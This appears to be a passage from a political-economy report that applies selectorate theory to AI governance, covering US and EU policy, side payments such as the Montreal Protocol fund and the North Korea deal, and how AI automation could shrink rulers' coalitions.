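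Trump has been firmer about international rules. At the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit in Shenzhen on 19 November, he rejected "globalist regulation" of AI and called the technology "almost completely good" with "some bad elements" that needed careful management (Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026)). Four days earlier, the United States and nine partners, including Britain, India and Japan, had signed a declaration on protecting sensitive technology and supply chains (ANI's *Trump Opposes Global Superintelligence Regulations at APEC Meeting*). The declaration is closer to a club good for the partners than to a global public good.

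American voters want more caution than this. In a late-September survey of 2,140 adults, 64 percent said AI was developing too fast, including 76 percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans (Labow, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026). About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China, and 67 percent disapproved of Trump's handling of AI (Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, 2026).

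Other poll answers suggest support for racing. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that most people favour more government restriction but also think the United States must develop AI faster than China. Very few want to stop AI development completely. A leader could cite this poll in favour of safety rules or against any agreement that let China catch up. The poll gives little evidence that voters would accept a loss to protect foreigners.

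Public concern may have affected the midterms, in which Democrats won both houses of Congress. In one exit poll, 56 percent of voters called AI and data centres a "crucial or major factor" in their choice for Congress, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), though the question combined the two issues. Voters also passed more than 40 local measures restricting data centres, whose effects on electricity bills and neighbourhoods are much easier to see than the risk of losing control of AI.

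Trump can't run for president again, so he has less personal reason to follow the polls than a first-term president would. Members of the new Congress have more reason to follow them, and are considering compulsory incident reporting, independent testing and a "kill switch", but AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) found no clear consensus among them in early December.

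The most developed bill, the FRONTIER Act, would apply to companies that use more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model. Its Democratic co-author, Lori Trahan, is rewriting it to let stricter state laws stand and to require audits when AI systems help build their successors (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Its Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, has not yet agreed to the changes, so his support is no longer assured. Whether the bill passes will help show how far a large coalition's wishes become policy.

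### Europe's binding rules

The European Union's AI Act already requires companies to assess and reduce the serious risks of their most capable models, and the European Commission can fine them up to 3 percent of their worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. The law presumes that a model is risky enough for these duties if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the FRONTIER Act's threshold. It exempts military systems and mostly does not regulate research on models that a company has not yet released.

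Coalition size can't explain the difference between EU and US rules on AI, since leaders in both depend on millions of voters. The location of the companies probably matters more. Most of the firms subject to the strictest EU duties are American, so European governments can protect their citizens largely at foreign companies' expense. During negotiations over the EU's AI Act in November 2023, France, Germany and Italy proposed codes of conduct instead of binding rules for foundation models. France and Germany had promising developers of their own, Mistral and Aleph Alpha.

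European self-interest still benefits other countries, because a company that tests a model for dangerous capabilities in order to sell it in Europe usually releases the same model elsewhere.

### Global goods that democracies have funded

Large-coalition governments have often paid for global public goods, but national self-interest could explain many of these cases. In 1988 the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the benefits to Americans of phasing down ozone-depleting chemicals would be many times the cost, even if no other country took part. NASA pays for most of the world's searches for dangerous asteroids, and in 2022 it crashed a spacecraft into an asteroid to test whether the impact would change its path. The mission cost about $325 million, far less than the US would lose if an asteroid destroyed one of its cities.

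America's programme against HIV, PEPFAR, is harder to explain in this way. The United States has spent more than $100 billion on it since 2003, mostly in Africa, and the government credits it with saving about 25 million lives. The United States may have partly wanted good relations with the recipients, but members of both parties supported the programme for two decades, partly on moral and religious grounds. Voters and politicians evidently care somewhat about foreigners, which the simple free-rider model leaves out. This support proved less secure in January 2025, when the Trump administration froze foreign aid, interrupting treatment in several countries.

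Governments with small coalitions can also contribute to this kind of effort. The Soviet Union proposed the worldwide campaign against smallpox in 1958 and donated more than a billion doses of vaccine, while the United States provided much of the money and expertise. Both countries had their own reason to want smallpox eradicated, since each had to keep vaccinating its population until then.

Britain, with less than 1 percent of the world's people, is the closest example for AI. In 2023 it committed £100 million to what became the AI Security Institute, which tests models built mainly by American companies and gives away its testing software. The spending partly serves Britain's own interests, since it brings prestige and early knowledge of threats. But under the free-rider model, a country of that size would probably leave the work to others. The institute's main limitation has been its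 dependence on developers' willingness to give it access to models before release.

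## Paying small-coalition rulers to comply with international agreements

A government that wants more AI safety than other countries supply can offer them a side payment, meaning money, technology or access in return for a policy they would not otherwise choose. Selectorate theory predicts that such deals are cheapest with small-coalition rulers, and that these rulers also neglect public goods at home.

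### The price of a concession

Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2007), in *Foreign Aid and Policy Concessions*, treat aid as a trade. The donor's leader wants a policy that will please her own voters, such as a military base or a trade opening. The recipient's leader can grant it, but his supporters dislike it, so he has to compensate them or risk losing them to a rival. Egypt is the standard example. In a passage reproduced in thirdwave's *Foreign Aid* (2015), Bueno de Mesquita attributes the country's large aid receipts to its peace with Israel.

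If the concession hurts each supporter as much as losing c units of private goods, compensating all W supporters takes about W × c units. If c is two, that comes to 60 units for the ruler with 30 supporters in Zeilberger's example and 6,000 for the ruler with 3,000.

This hundredfold gap is too large, for two reasons. Members of the coalition of 30 already receive 347 units each and would barely notice two more, so the same offence takes more money to put right. The leader with 3,000 supporters can also compensate them partly through the public good, which reaches them all at once. Reworking the example for a concession that lowers each supporter's benefit by 0.1 gives prices of about 56 and 480 a round, a ninefold gap. (This assumes that the challenger would cancel the deal.)

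In the 2007 model, rulers with large selectorates are also more likely to receive aid, as the loyalty norm would suggest. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2009), in *A Political Economy of Aid*, conclude that the trade benefits both leaders and harms only the recipient's citizens. That conclusion may not carry over to AI, because a safety rule bought from a dictator could protect his citizens too, although the payment would still help keep him in power.

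### What aid records show

The 2009 article tested the model on aid from individual OECD governments between 1960 and 2001. Donors were rich countries with large coalitions, and relatively poor countries with small coalitions were the most likely to receive aid. Among recipients, however, the amount rose with coalition size, wealth and the importance of the policy at stake. Charity would not explain why richer recipients got more. In the model, a leader with more supporters to compensate will not change policy for a small sum.

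Bormann and colleagues call the article's results for coalition size "mixed at best". The model predicts that aid first rises with the recipient's coalition size and then falls, but the published estimates curve the opposite way and imply about 40 percent more aid at the highest coalition score than at the lowest. Using their own measure, based on ethnic groups in government, Bormann and colleagues reported that aid fell as the coalition grew, at every size. However, their printed coefficients imply that aid starts to rise at a score of about 0.92, and the coefficients are too large to take literally. The reported decline agrees with the theory's 2003 version, but the two measures of coalition size lead to opposite conclusions about whether rulers with smaller coalitions receive more aid.

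Researchers can test whether aid buys concessions by counting votes in the United Nations General Assembly. Since 1985, American law has required the State Department to identify important votes and required aid officials to take them into account. *Does US Aid Buy UN General Assembly Votes?* covers 143 countries from 1973 to 2002 and finds strong evidence that American aid buys votes, mainly through general budget support and untied grants, the kinds of aid a government can spend most freely. It finds no comparable pattern for the other G7 donors.

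It is less clear whether autocrats sell their votes more cheaply than democracies do. Carter and Stone (2014), in *Democracy and Multilateralism*, note that democracies side with the United States on important votes more often than other countries do. This could be because they are easier to influence, or because they already agree with Washington and need no payment. An earlier draft, Carter and Stone (2010), *Sincere or Strategic?*, found that linking aid to votes did change how recipients voted. *Yet another look at vote buying in the UN General* (2020) objects that their statistical method suits a single encounter, whereas donors and recipients deal with each other every year.

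*Aid for Vote?* argues that a lone donor buying support should spend its money on opponents, while a donor with a rival must also pay its friends to keep them. As this predicts, American aid favoured countries with unfriendly positions only after the Cold War. If Washington and Beijing both offered AI technology in exchange for support, even states that already favoured safety rules could ask for something in return.

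### Hidden breaches and dangerous concessions

In the basic trade, the ruler delivers and the donor pays. A promise to test AI models or limit training is different, because the ruler can take the money and break the promise in secret. Suppose the donor pays every round and stops for good if it catches a breach, which happens with probability q. If keeping the promise costs the ruler k a round, he keeps it only if the payment is at least

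k × [1 + (1 − δ)/(δ·q)]

where δ is again the weight he puts on the next round. With δ at 0.5, a payment must be three times the cost if the donor catches half of all breaches, and 21 times if it catches one in twenty.

Some concessions also make the ruler more likely to lose office. If a concession raises that chance by five percentage points a round, he will want compensation for the surplus he might lose as well as for his supporters' complaints. The table combines these new calculations, which use Zeilberger's example.

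| Concession that costs each supporter 0.1 of benefit | Price with 30 supporters | Price with 3,000 supporters |
|---|---|---|
| The ruler delivers before the donor pays | 56 | 480 |
| The donor catches half of all breaches | 168 | 1,440 |
| The donor catches one breach in twenty | 1,176 | 10,080 |
| The ruler delivers first, but his risk of losing office rises by five points | 1,456 | 685 |

Down each column, the price depends more on detection and danger than on the original grievance. The small-coalition ruler is no longer clearly the cheaper seller either. If journalists and whistleblowers expose half the breaches in a country with a large coalition but only one in twenty-five under a dictator, the two prices are about equal. For the dangerous concession the dictator costs twice as much, because he has more to lose. (If both leaders also valued office itself at 100,000 a round, their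 prices would be close.)

Donors and governments often do not uphold their commitments in aid deals, according to AidData, a research group that tracks development finance. One theory holds that strategically important recipients can ignore aid conditions because donors enforce them only on countries they can risk offending. Girod and Tobin (2016), in *Take the Money and Run*, point to many exceptions, including important countries that complied and unimportant ones that did not.

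### The Multilateral Fund

The 1987 Montreal Protocol, which restricted chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, is the most successful case of paying governments to comply. China and India, whose use of the chemicals was expected to grow, would not join without help. In 1990 the parties agreed to create a Multilateral Fund, with $160 million for its first three years and another $80 million if both countries joined, which they soon did. Members had also agreed to restrict trade in the chemicals with countries outside the treaty, which gave those countries another reason to join.

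The Montreal Protocol's Multilateral Fund pays the "agreed incremental costs" of switching to substitutes for ozone-depleting chemicals, and donors had contributed more than $4 billion by the early 2020s. Developing countries had to stop producing and using CFCs, the main group of these chemicals, by 2010, and nearly all did.

Two contracts from 1999 allow a rough test of the theory. The Fund promised China $150 million to close a CFC industry producing about 45,000 tonnes a year, and India $82 million to close one producing about 22,600 tonnes. That is roughly $3,300 a tonne for China and $3,600 for India, although India's leaders depended on hundreds of millions of voters. Coalition size hardly affected the price because the Fund compensated factories instead of a ruler's supporters, and closing the factories threatened neither government.

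The Fund also paid in yearly instalments, after outside auditors had confirmed each cut. Some producers still cheated. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11, one of the banned chemicals, had been rising since about 2012. Outsiders could detect the breach because the gas drifted across a border. A study the next year used air samples from South Korea and Japan to trace at least 40 to 60 percent of the increase to eastern China. Chinese authorities cracked down on illegal producers, and by 2019 emissions had fallen sharply.

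Under the Kyoto Protocol, factories making the refrigerant HCFC-22 could earn carbon credits by destroying HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas produced as waste. In 2007 the legal scholar Michael Wara estimated that buyers would pay about €4.7 billion for work costing less than €100 million. Some plants could earn more from destroying the waste than from selling the refrigerant, which gave them a reason to produce more waste. When the European Union decided to stop accepting the credits, an official of the Chinese fund that collected revenue from them warned that factories would release the gas. A government paid to shut down dangerous AI projects could similarly start a few to be paid for closing them.

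### The Agreed Framework with North Korea

North Korea is a harder case, because the United States wanted it to give up a weapons programme. In October 1994 the two governments signed the Agreed Framework, under which North Korea would freeze its plutonium reactor at Yongbyon, the two larger reactors it was building and the plant that extracted the plutonium, with international inspectors monitoring the freeze. In return it would get two reactors of a type less suited to making weapons, with a target date of 2003, and 500,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil a year until the first one was ready.

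The United States paid about $400 million, mostly for oil. The work on the new reactors cost more than $1.5 billion, most of it paid by South Korea and Japan. The freeze lasted eight years. The CIA later estimated that the two unfinished reactors could have produced about 275 kilograms of plutonium a year, enough for dozens of bombs. Judged on plutonium alone, the price was low, as the theory predicts for a ruler who depends on few supporters.

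But the inspectors could see only Yongbyon. By the late 1990s North Korea was buying equipment to enrich uranium, another route to a bomb, with help from the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan. When American intelligence suspected a secret site inside a mountain at Kumchang-ri in 1998, North Korea demanded $300 million for a visit. The United States denied paying for access, but it increased food aid, and an American team found empty tunnels there in 1999. In 2000 North Korea asked for $1 billion a year to stop exporting missiles, and the United States refused.

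The United States also delivered late. Republicans who disliked the deal won control of Congress a few weeks after the signing, oil shipments fell behind schedule, and workers did not pour the first concrete for the reactors until August 2002. That October, American officials confronted North Korea about uranium enrichment. The oil shipments stopped, North Korea expelled the inspectors, and in October 2006 it tested its first nuclear weapon.

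The record supports both the agreement's defenders, who blame American delays, and its critics, who blame North Korean cheating. North Korea could end its freeze and the United States could stop its yearly deliveries, so neither had much reason to rely on the agreement.

Money also probably could not have bought complete disarmament, because the Kim family saw the weapons as protection against removal. Libya's Muammar Gaddafi gave up his nuclear programme in 2003 in return for better relations with the West. NATO aircraft helped rebels overthrow him in 2011, and North Korea's foreign ministry said that Libya had been tricked into disarming. A ruler who thinks AI will protect him from invasion or revolt may likewise refuse to give it up for money.

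### Chips and model access as payment

Several proposals would offer AI technology in exchange for safety commitments. In *Chips for Peace* (2024), the lawyer Cullen O'Keefe suggested that the United States and its allies regulate their own advanced AI, share its benefits with other countries and cooperate to stop outsiders from undercutting the rules. In an October 2024 essay, Dario Amodei proposed that democracies share AI's benefits with a growing group of countries that support their strategy. Both drew on Atoms for Peace, the American programme of the 1950s that shared nuclear technology in return for promises of peaceful use. Shared technology can still be diverted to weapons, as when India made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in a reactor supplied by Canada, with American heavy water.

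The price of a ruler's compliance depends on the form of payment. Bermeo (2016), in *Aid is Not Oil*, criticises Bueno de Mesquita and Smith for assuming that aid is equivalent to cash. She distinguishes fungible aid, which frees a government's money for other uses, from aid for things the government would not have bought. Rulers prefer fungible aid, so buying a favour with the other kind costs more. Democratic donors may still choose non-fungible aid, because cash helps a dictator hold on to power. In her data on 129 developing countries from 1973 to 2010, aid was associated with a lower chance of democratic change during the Cold War, but afterwards only in strategically important recipients.

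Applied to AI, this reasoning implies that advanced chips are close to cash, though this is an inference. A ruler can give chips to a favoured company or use them for surveillance, and he keeps them if he later breaks his promise. Access to a model over the internet is harder to divert, and the supplier can cut it off. Each dollar spent on access should therefore buy less compliance, but the agreement should be easier to enforce. Access also becomes less valuable as free alternatives improve.

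The Gulf monarchies are the nearest thing to an observed case. In April 2024 Microsoft announced a $1.5 billion investment in G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates that had agreed to phase out Chinese equipment. In November 2025 the US government authorised exports of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips, or their equivalent, to G42 and the same number to Humain, a Saudi state company, subject to security and reporting requirements. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the Emirati president's brother and national security adviser, chairs G42, so the payment went to a member of the inner circle, much as the theory predicts. However, the concession was about China and technology leaks, and did not require tests for dangerous capabilities.

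These states were too rich to need aid, but they could not buy the best chips without American permission. The most promising governments to pay for safety commitments would likewise want to host large data centres, lack chip industries of their own and not regard advanced AI as essential to their survival. They could agree to report large training runs, let inspectors count chips and refuse customers who evade rules elsewhere. Such deals could stop careless companies from moving to the country with the weakest rules. They would do less to restrain a ruler who wanted a secret military programme.

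### Why China is a different kind of seller

China has a small coalition by the theory's electoral measures, but it otherwise has little in common with aid recipients. In total, OECD donors gave about $212 billion in official development aid in 2024, roughly 1 percent of China's national income. It would be hard to get Congress to approve a payment large enough to influence the Politburo.

Technology is also an awkward thing to offer a rival in return for compliance. China would most want advanced chips, and those would help it build the systems that the agreement was meant to restrain. Depending on an American supplier also has drawbacks for Beijing. In September 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that China's internet regulator had told large companies to stop buying a chip that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. When Donald Trump agreed that December to let Nvidia sell its more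 powerful H200 chip to China, he asked for a quarter of the revenue rather than a safety commitment.

The concession would probably also fall in the bottom row of the table. Chinese leaders connect AI with military strength and political security, so they might see a deal that left them permanently behind as a threat to their rule. In that case, the small coalition would make their compliance more expensive to buy.

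Sharing the gains from AI might still reduce the pressure to race, as it does in Roussel and colleagues' model. But the winner would have to keep its promise to share after gaining an enormous advantage. A country that doubted that the United States would deliver fuel oil would have more reason to doubt that promise.

Russia accepted American money to dismantle nuclear weapons after 1991, when its economy was collapsing. Earlier, while the Soviet Union was still a rival, it agreed to limits on its weapons in exchange for limits on American ones. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, it destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States destroyed 846, and each let the other's inspectors live beside one of its missile plants. A similar bargain over AI would cost the United States little money but would require it to accept limits and foreign inspectors at its own companies.

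## How AI could shrink the coalition a ruler needs

The calculations of prices and incentives so far hold the size of a ruler's winning coalition fixed, but AI could shrink it. A government that gets its income from automated industry depends less on its workers, and one that automates its offices and army needs the loyalty of fewer officials and soldiers. The closest historical parallel is governments that rely on income from oil or foreign aid.

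### What governments do with oil and aid

Bueno de Mesquita and Smith call this kind of income "free resources" because it doesn't depend on how much the population works. In their 2008 model, a ruler who has it is more likely to respond to unrest by cutting public goods, since she depends less on a productive population. Oil also gives citizens a stronger motive to rebel, because they receive little of the money when the ruler's coalition is small.

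They tested this on 108 countries between 1972 and 1994. Their measure of people's freedom to organise combined civil liberties, the number of radios per person, the number of general strikes, and whether figures for the government's tax revenue were available. They treated unrest as growing when protests, riots, strikes, assassination attempts and revolutions were more common overall than five years earlier. They then measured freedom again five years after that.

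Where unrest was growing and the coalition was smallest, additional oil exports or aid worth 10 percent of GDP were associated with a fall of about a fifth of a standard deviation in these freedoms. In countries with the largest coalitions, oil and aid made no significant difference. In a separate analysis of 134 countries, the same amount of additional oil under small coalitions was associated with a later drop of about 0.02 in the coalition score, which runs from 0 to 1. One of their examples of a ruler strengthening his hold on power is Chad, where a 2005 change in the law allowed the president a third term.

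The evidence on unrest is weaker. According to the theory, oil should matter mainly when a revolt threatens, but under small coalitions the estimated effect of oil on freedoms was larger where unrest was falling (−0.014 for each percentage point of GDP, compared with −0.010). The study also counts general strikes as both unrest and freedom, which blurs the comparison. The study is therefore better evidence that oil is associated with repression under small coalitions than that oil determines how rulers respond to a revolt.

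### Fear of a revolt and fear of a coup

In their 2022 study, Bueno de Mesquita and Smith estimated how much leaders change their coalitions when they face a risk of coup or revolution. A ten-point rise in the estimated chance of a coup was associated with a fall of about 0.04 in the coalition score over three years. The same rise in the chance of a revolution was associated with an increase of about 0.014.

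Coalition scores in the middle of the range were the least stable. Over three years, the change that the model could not predict was typically about 0.1 at a score of 0.4 and about 0.03 at a score of 0.8. Scores for established democracies rarely moved much.

The study's main analysis leaves out oil and aid, so it does not retest the earlier finding. Its estimates of danger are also rough, explaining less than 10 percent of the variation within countries in when revolts and coups happen. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith expected this, because leaders who see a threat coming usually act to prevent it. This explanation is reasonable, but it makes the estimates hard to check.

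Applying these results to AI is inference. If AI surveillance made revolts less likely, a ruler would have less reason to enlarge her coalition, but fear of a coup would still give her a reason to shrink it. The effect would probably be strongest in countries between autocracy and democracy, where coalitions already change most.

### When the powerful no longer need workers

In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, the economist Carvalho (2025) describes a future in which AI matches people at most mental work and those in power no longer need most of the population. He presents this as an unlikely worst case. His essay has no formal model and does not use selectorate theory, but its central claim is similar to the one about oil.

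Carvalho argues that European elites gave up some wealth and power in the nineteenth and twentieth centuries because unrest threatened their safety and stopped production. They also had an interest in schools and hospitals because they needed skilled, healthy workers. If AI and robots did the work, both reasons would weaken. The elite could then dismantle public education and pensions, and would have no material reason to fund the universal basic income that many people expect AI to pay for. Some public goods, such as medical research, could become club goods, available only to the rich.

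Carvalho also expects AI to make protest easier to suppress. He cites research by Beraja and colleagues, who found that local governments in China bought facial-recognition systems in response to unrest and that the purchases reduced it.

The record of oil states supports only part of this. In the 2008 study, oil was associated with fewer freedoms but had no similarly strong link to health. The Gulf monarchies, which have small coalitions and large oil revenues, provide their citizens with free health care and schooling. They may do so partly because they fear unrest, which also helped explain China's welfare spending. AI policing could reduce that fear, so the comparison with oil may understate the danger.

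A contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum does apply selectorate theory directly, arguing that AI reduces the number of people a coalition needs, so political systems will favour smaller groups at everyone else's expense. The contributor expects the change to speed up because these groups would race to consolidate power before the weak points of AI infrastructure became critical, and says that infrastructure could become a focus of international conflict. These are assertions, because selectorate theory explains why a ruler would want a smaller coalition but does not predict how, or how fast, technology changes the number of people she needs.

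### The same ruler with an automated income

We can use the theory to work out what would follow if AI did have these effects, because its model already includes coalition size (W) and income that does not depend on the population (R). The table compares Zeilberger's example, in which taxes supply nearly all the revenue, with a case in which automated industry provides a fixed income of 100,000. The surpluses in the last column were calculated for this report.

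| Coalition size | Public good, tax income | Public good, automated income | Ruler's surplus, tax income | Ruler's surplus, automated income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 666 | 375 | 4,100 | 10,600 |
| 300 | 352 | 65 | 20,800 | 53,500 |
| 30 | 229 | 5 | 28,000 | 72,200 |

If automation also cut the coalition from 3,000 to 300, the public good would fall from 666 units to 65 and the ruler's surplus would rise thirteenfold.

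AI could make the country richer, which would offset some of the loss. When the model takes income as given, everything the ruler provides rises in proportion to it. To supply the original 666 units with 300 supporters, she would need an income of about 1.03 million, seven times what the ruler with 3,000 supporters collected. The model does not cover whether AI could raise income that much.

### What this does to spending on AI risk

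A ruler who depends on taxes has a financial reason to protect people whose support she does not need. If her income came from automated production instead, an AI-designed disease that killed many workers but left the data centres and power stations running would not reduce her revenue. The prediction that rulers with small coalitions neglect catastrophic AI risk therefore becomes stronger for disasters that spare the regime.

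The ruler's incentive to prevent a regime-ending catastrophe grows, because she has more surplus to lose. With δ at 0.5 and no value placed on holding office itself, lowering the risk by one percentage point would be worth 535 to the ruler with 300 supporters and an automated income, compared with 41 to the ruler with 3,000 supporters and a tax income.

If AI systems ran a ruler's police and army, she might also spend heavily on making them obedient. But a system that obeys her perfectly could still be dangerous to everyone else, so this spending would protect the public only from dangers that also threaten her.

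A larger surplus gives the ruler no extra reason to slow AI development, because the cost of a pause rises in proportion. With δ at 0.5, a pause that took a tenth of her automated income for one round would benefit her only if it lowered the chance of catastrophe by more than ten percentage points.

### Whether democracies are protected

Elected leaders face some of the same incentive changes even if their coalitions stay large. If the ruler with 3,000 supporters replaced her 143,000 of revenue with an equal automated income, she would provide 536 units of the public good instead of 666, and her surplus would rise from 4,100 to about 15,100. She would still need her voters' support, but making them more productive would no longer raise her revenue.

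The history of oil is somewhat reassuring for democracies. Norway has had a large oil income since the 1970s and is still a stable democracy, and the 2008 study found no significant effect of oil and aid on freedoms under large coalitions. But the study's estimated link between oil and a shrinking coalition was almost as strong for the largest coalitions as for the smallest (−0.012 compared with −0.016), and the difference was not statistically significant.

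The coalition a leader needs could also shrink in democracies without any change in electoral rules. Carvalho expects income tax revenue to fall while unemployed workers need more welfare. Governments would have to negotiate with AI companies to cover the shortfall, and the companies would gain influence over how governments spent the money. A leader might then depend more on a few executives than on voters.

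Researchers might not notice such a shift, because the coalition scores created by the theory's founders do not count supporters. A country could keep its top score even as its leader came to need fewer supporters.

### People a ruler would still need

Unlike oil income, AI income does not automatically come under the government's control. Oil stays in the ground until the state or its partners extract it, whereas an AI company can record its profits in a low-tax country. Carvalho expects governments outside the United States to have particular trouble taxing American AI companies. He also suggests that wealthy families could use robots to make what they need, leaving no sales to tax. In many countries, AI might therefore leave the government poorer and still dependent on the remaining workers.

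A ruler with automated industry would also need people to keep it running. Carvalho reports that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes 92 percent of the world's most advanced processors, and that only one company, in the Netherlands, makes the machines that print them. Data centres need a lot of electricity. Chip makers, engineers and power-plant operators could stop a ruler's machines, much as soldiers can refuse to fire, so they might become essential supporters.

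Because few people could do these jobs, those who did them would have the bargaining power that supporters have when the selectorate is small. A ruler could not easily replace an engineer with rare skills, and a foreign supplier is outside her selectorate.

This would limit her power but might not help the public, because a coalition of a few hundred engineers and suppliers is still small enough for her to reward with private goods. The coalition's interests would matter more than its size, as Hanson and Gallagher found in East Asia. Engineers might insist on safety because they understand the dangers better than generals do, but their income would depend on building more AI.

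Existing supporters could also resist being replaced. In Bueno de Mesquita and Smith's numerical example, when a coalition of more than about 377 members shrinks slightly, even those who keep their places are slightly worse off, because the ruler can spend less to keep them loyal. Generals who expect machines to replace them have a reason to remove the ruler first. In 2019, the presidents of Algeria and Sudan fell when their own supporters turned on them after weeks of mass protest. An army of obedient machines would remove that threat, but the ruler would have to stay in power long enough to build it.

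Carvalho thinks economic power could become concentrated through small adaptations that attract little political attention. If the state automated its work in the same way, each step would harm only a few officials or officers, who could not stop it alone.

Automation has been gradual so far. Rich democracies still get most of their revenue from taxes on wages, payrolls and consumption, and every army still depends on soldiers. Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson, whose history of technology Carvalho discusses, predicted in 2023 that AI would lower many people's wages without causing mass joblessness. If they are right, governments will still need healthy, educated workers for revenue and so will still have that motive to protect them. But their forecast assumed that AI's abilities would remain limited, while Carvalho's scenario assumes faster progress. Past adoption is weaker evidence about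 systems that could take over whole jobs.
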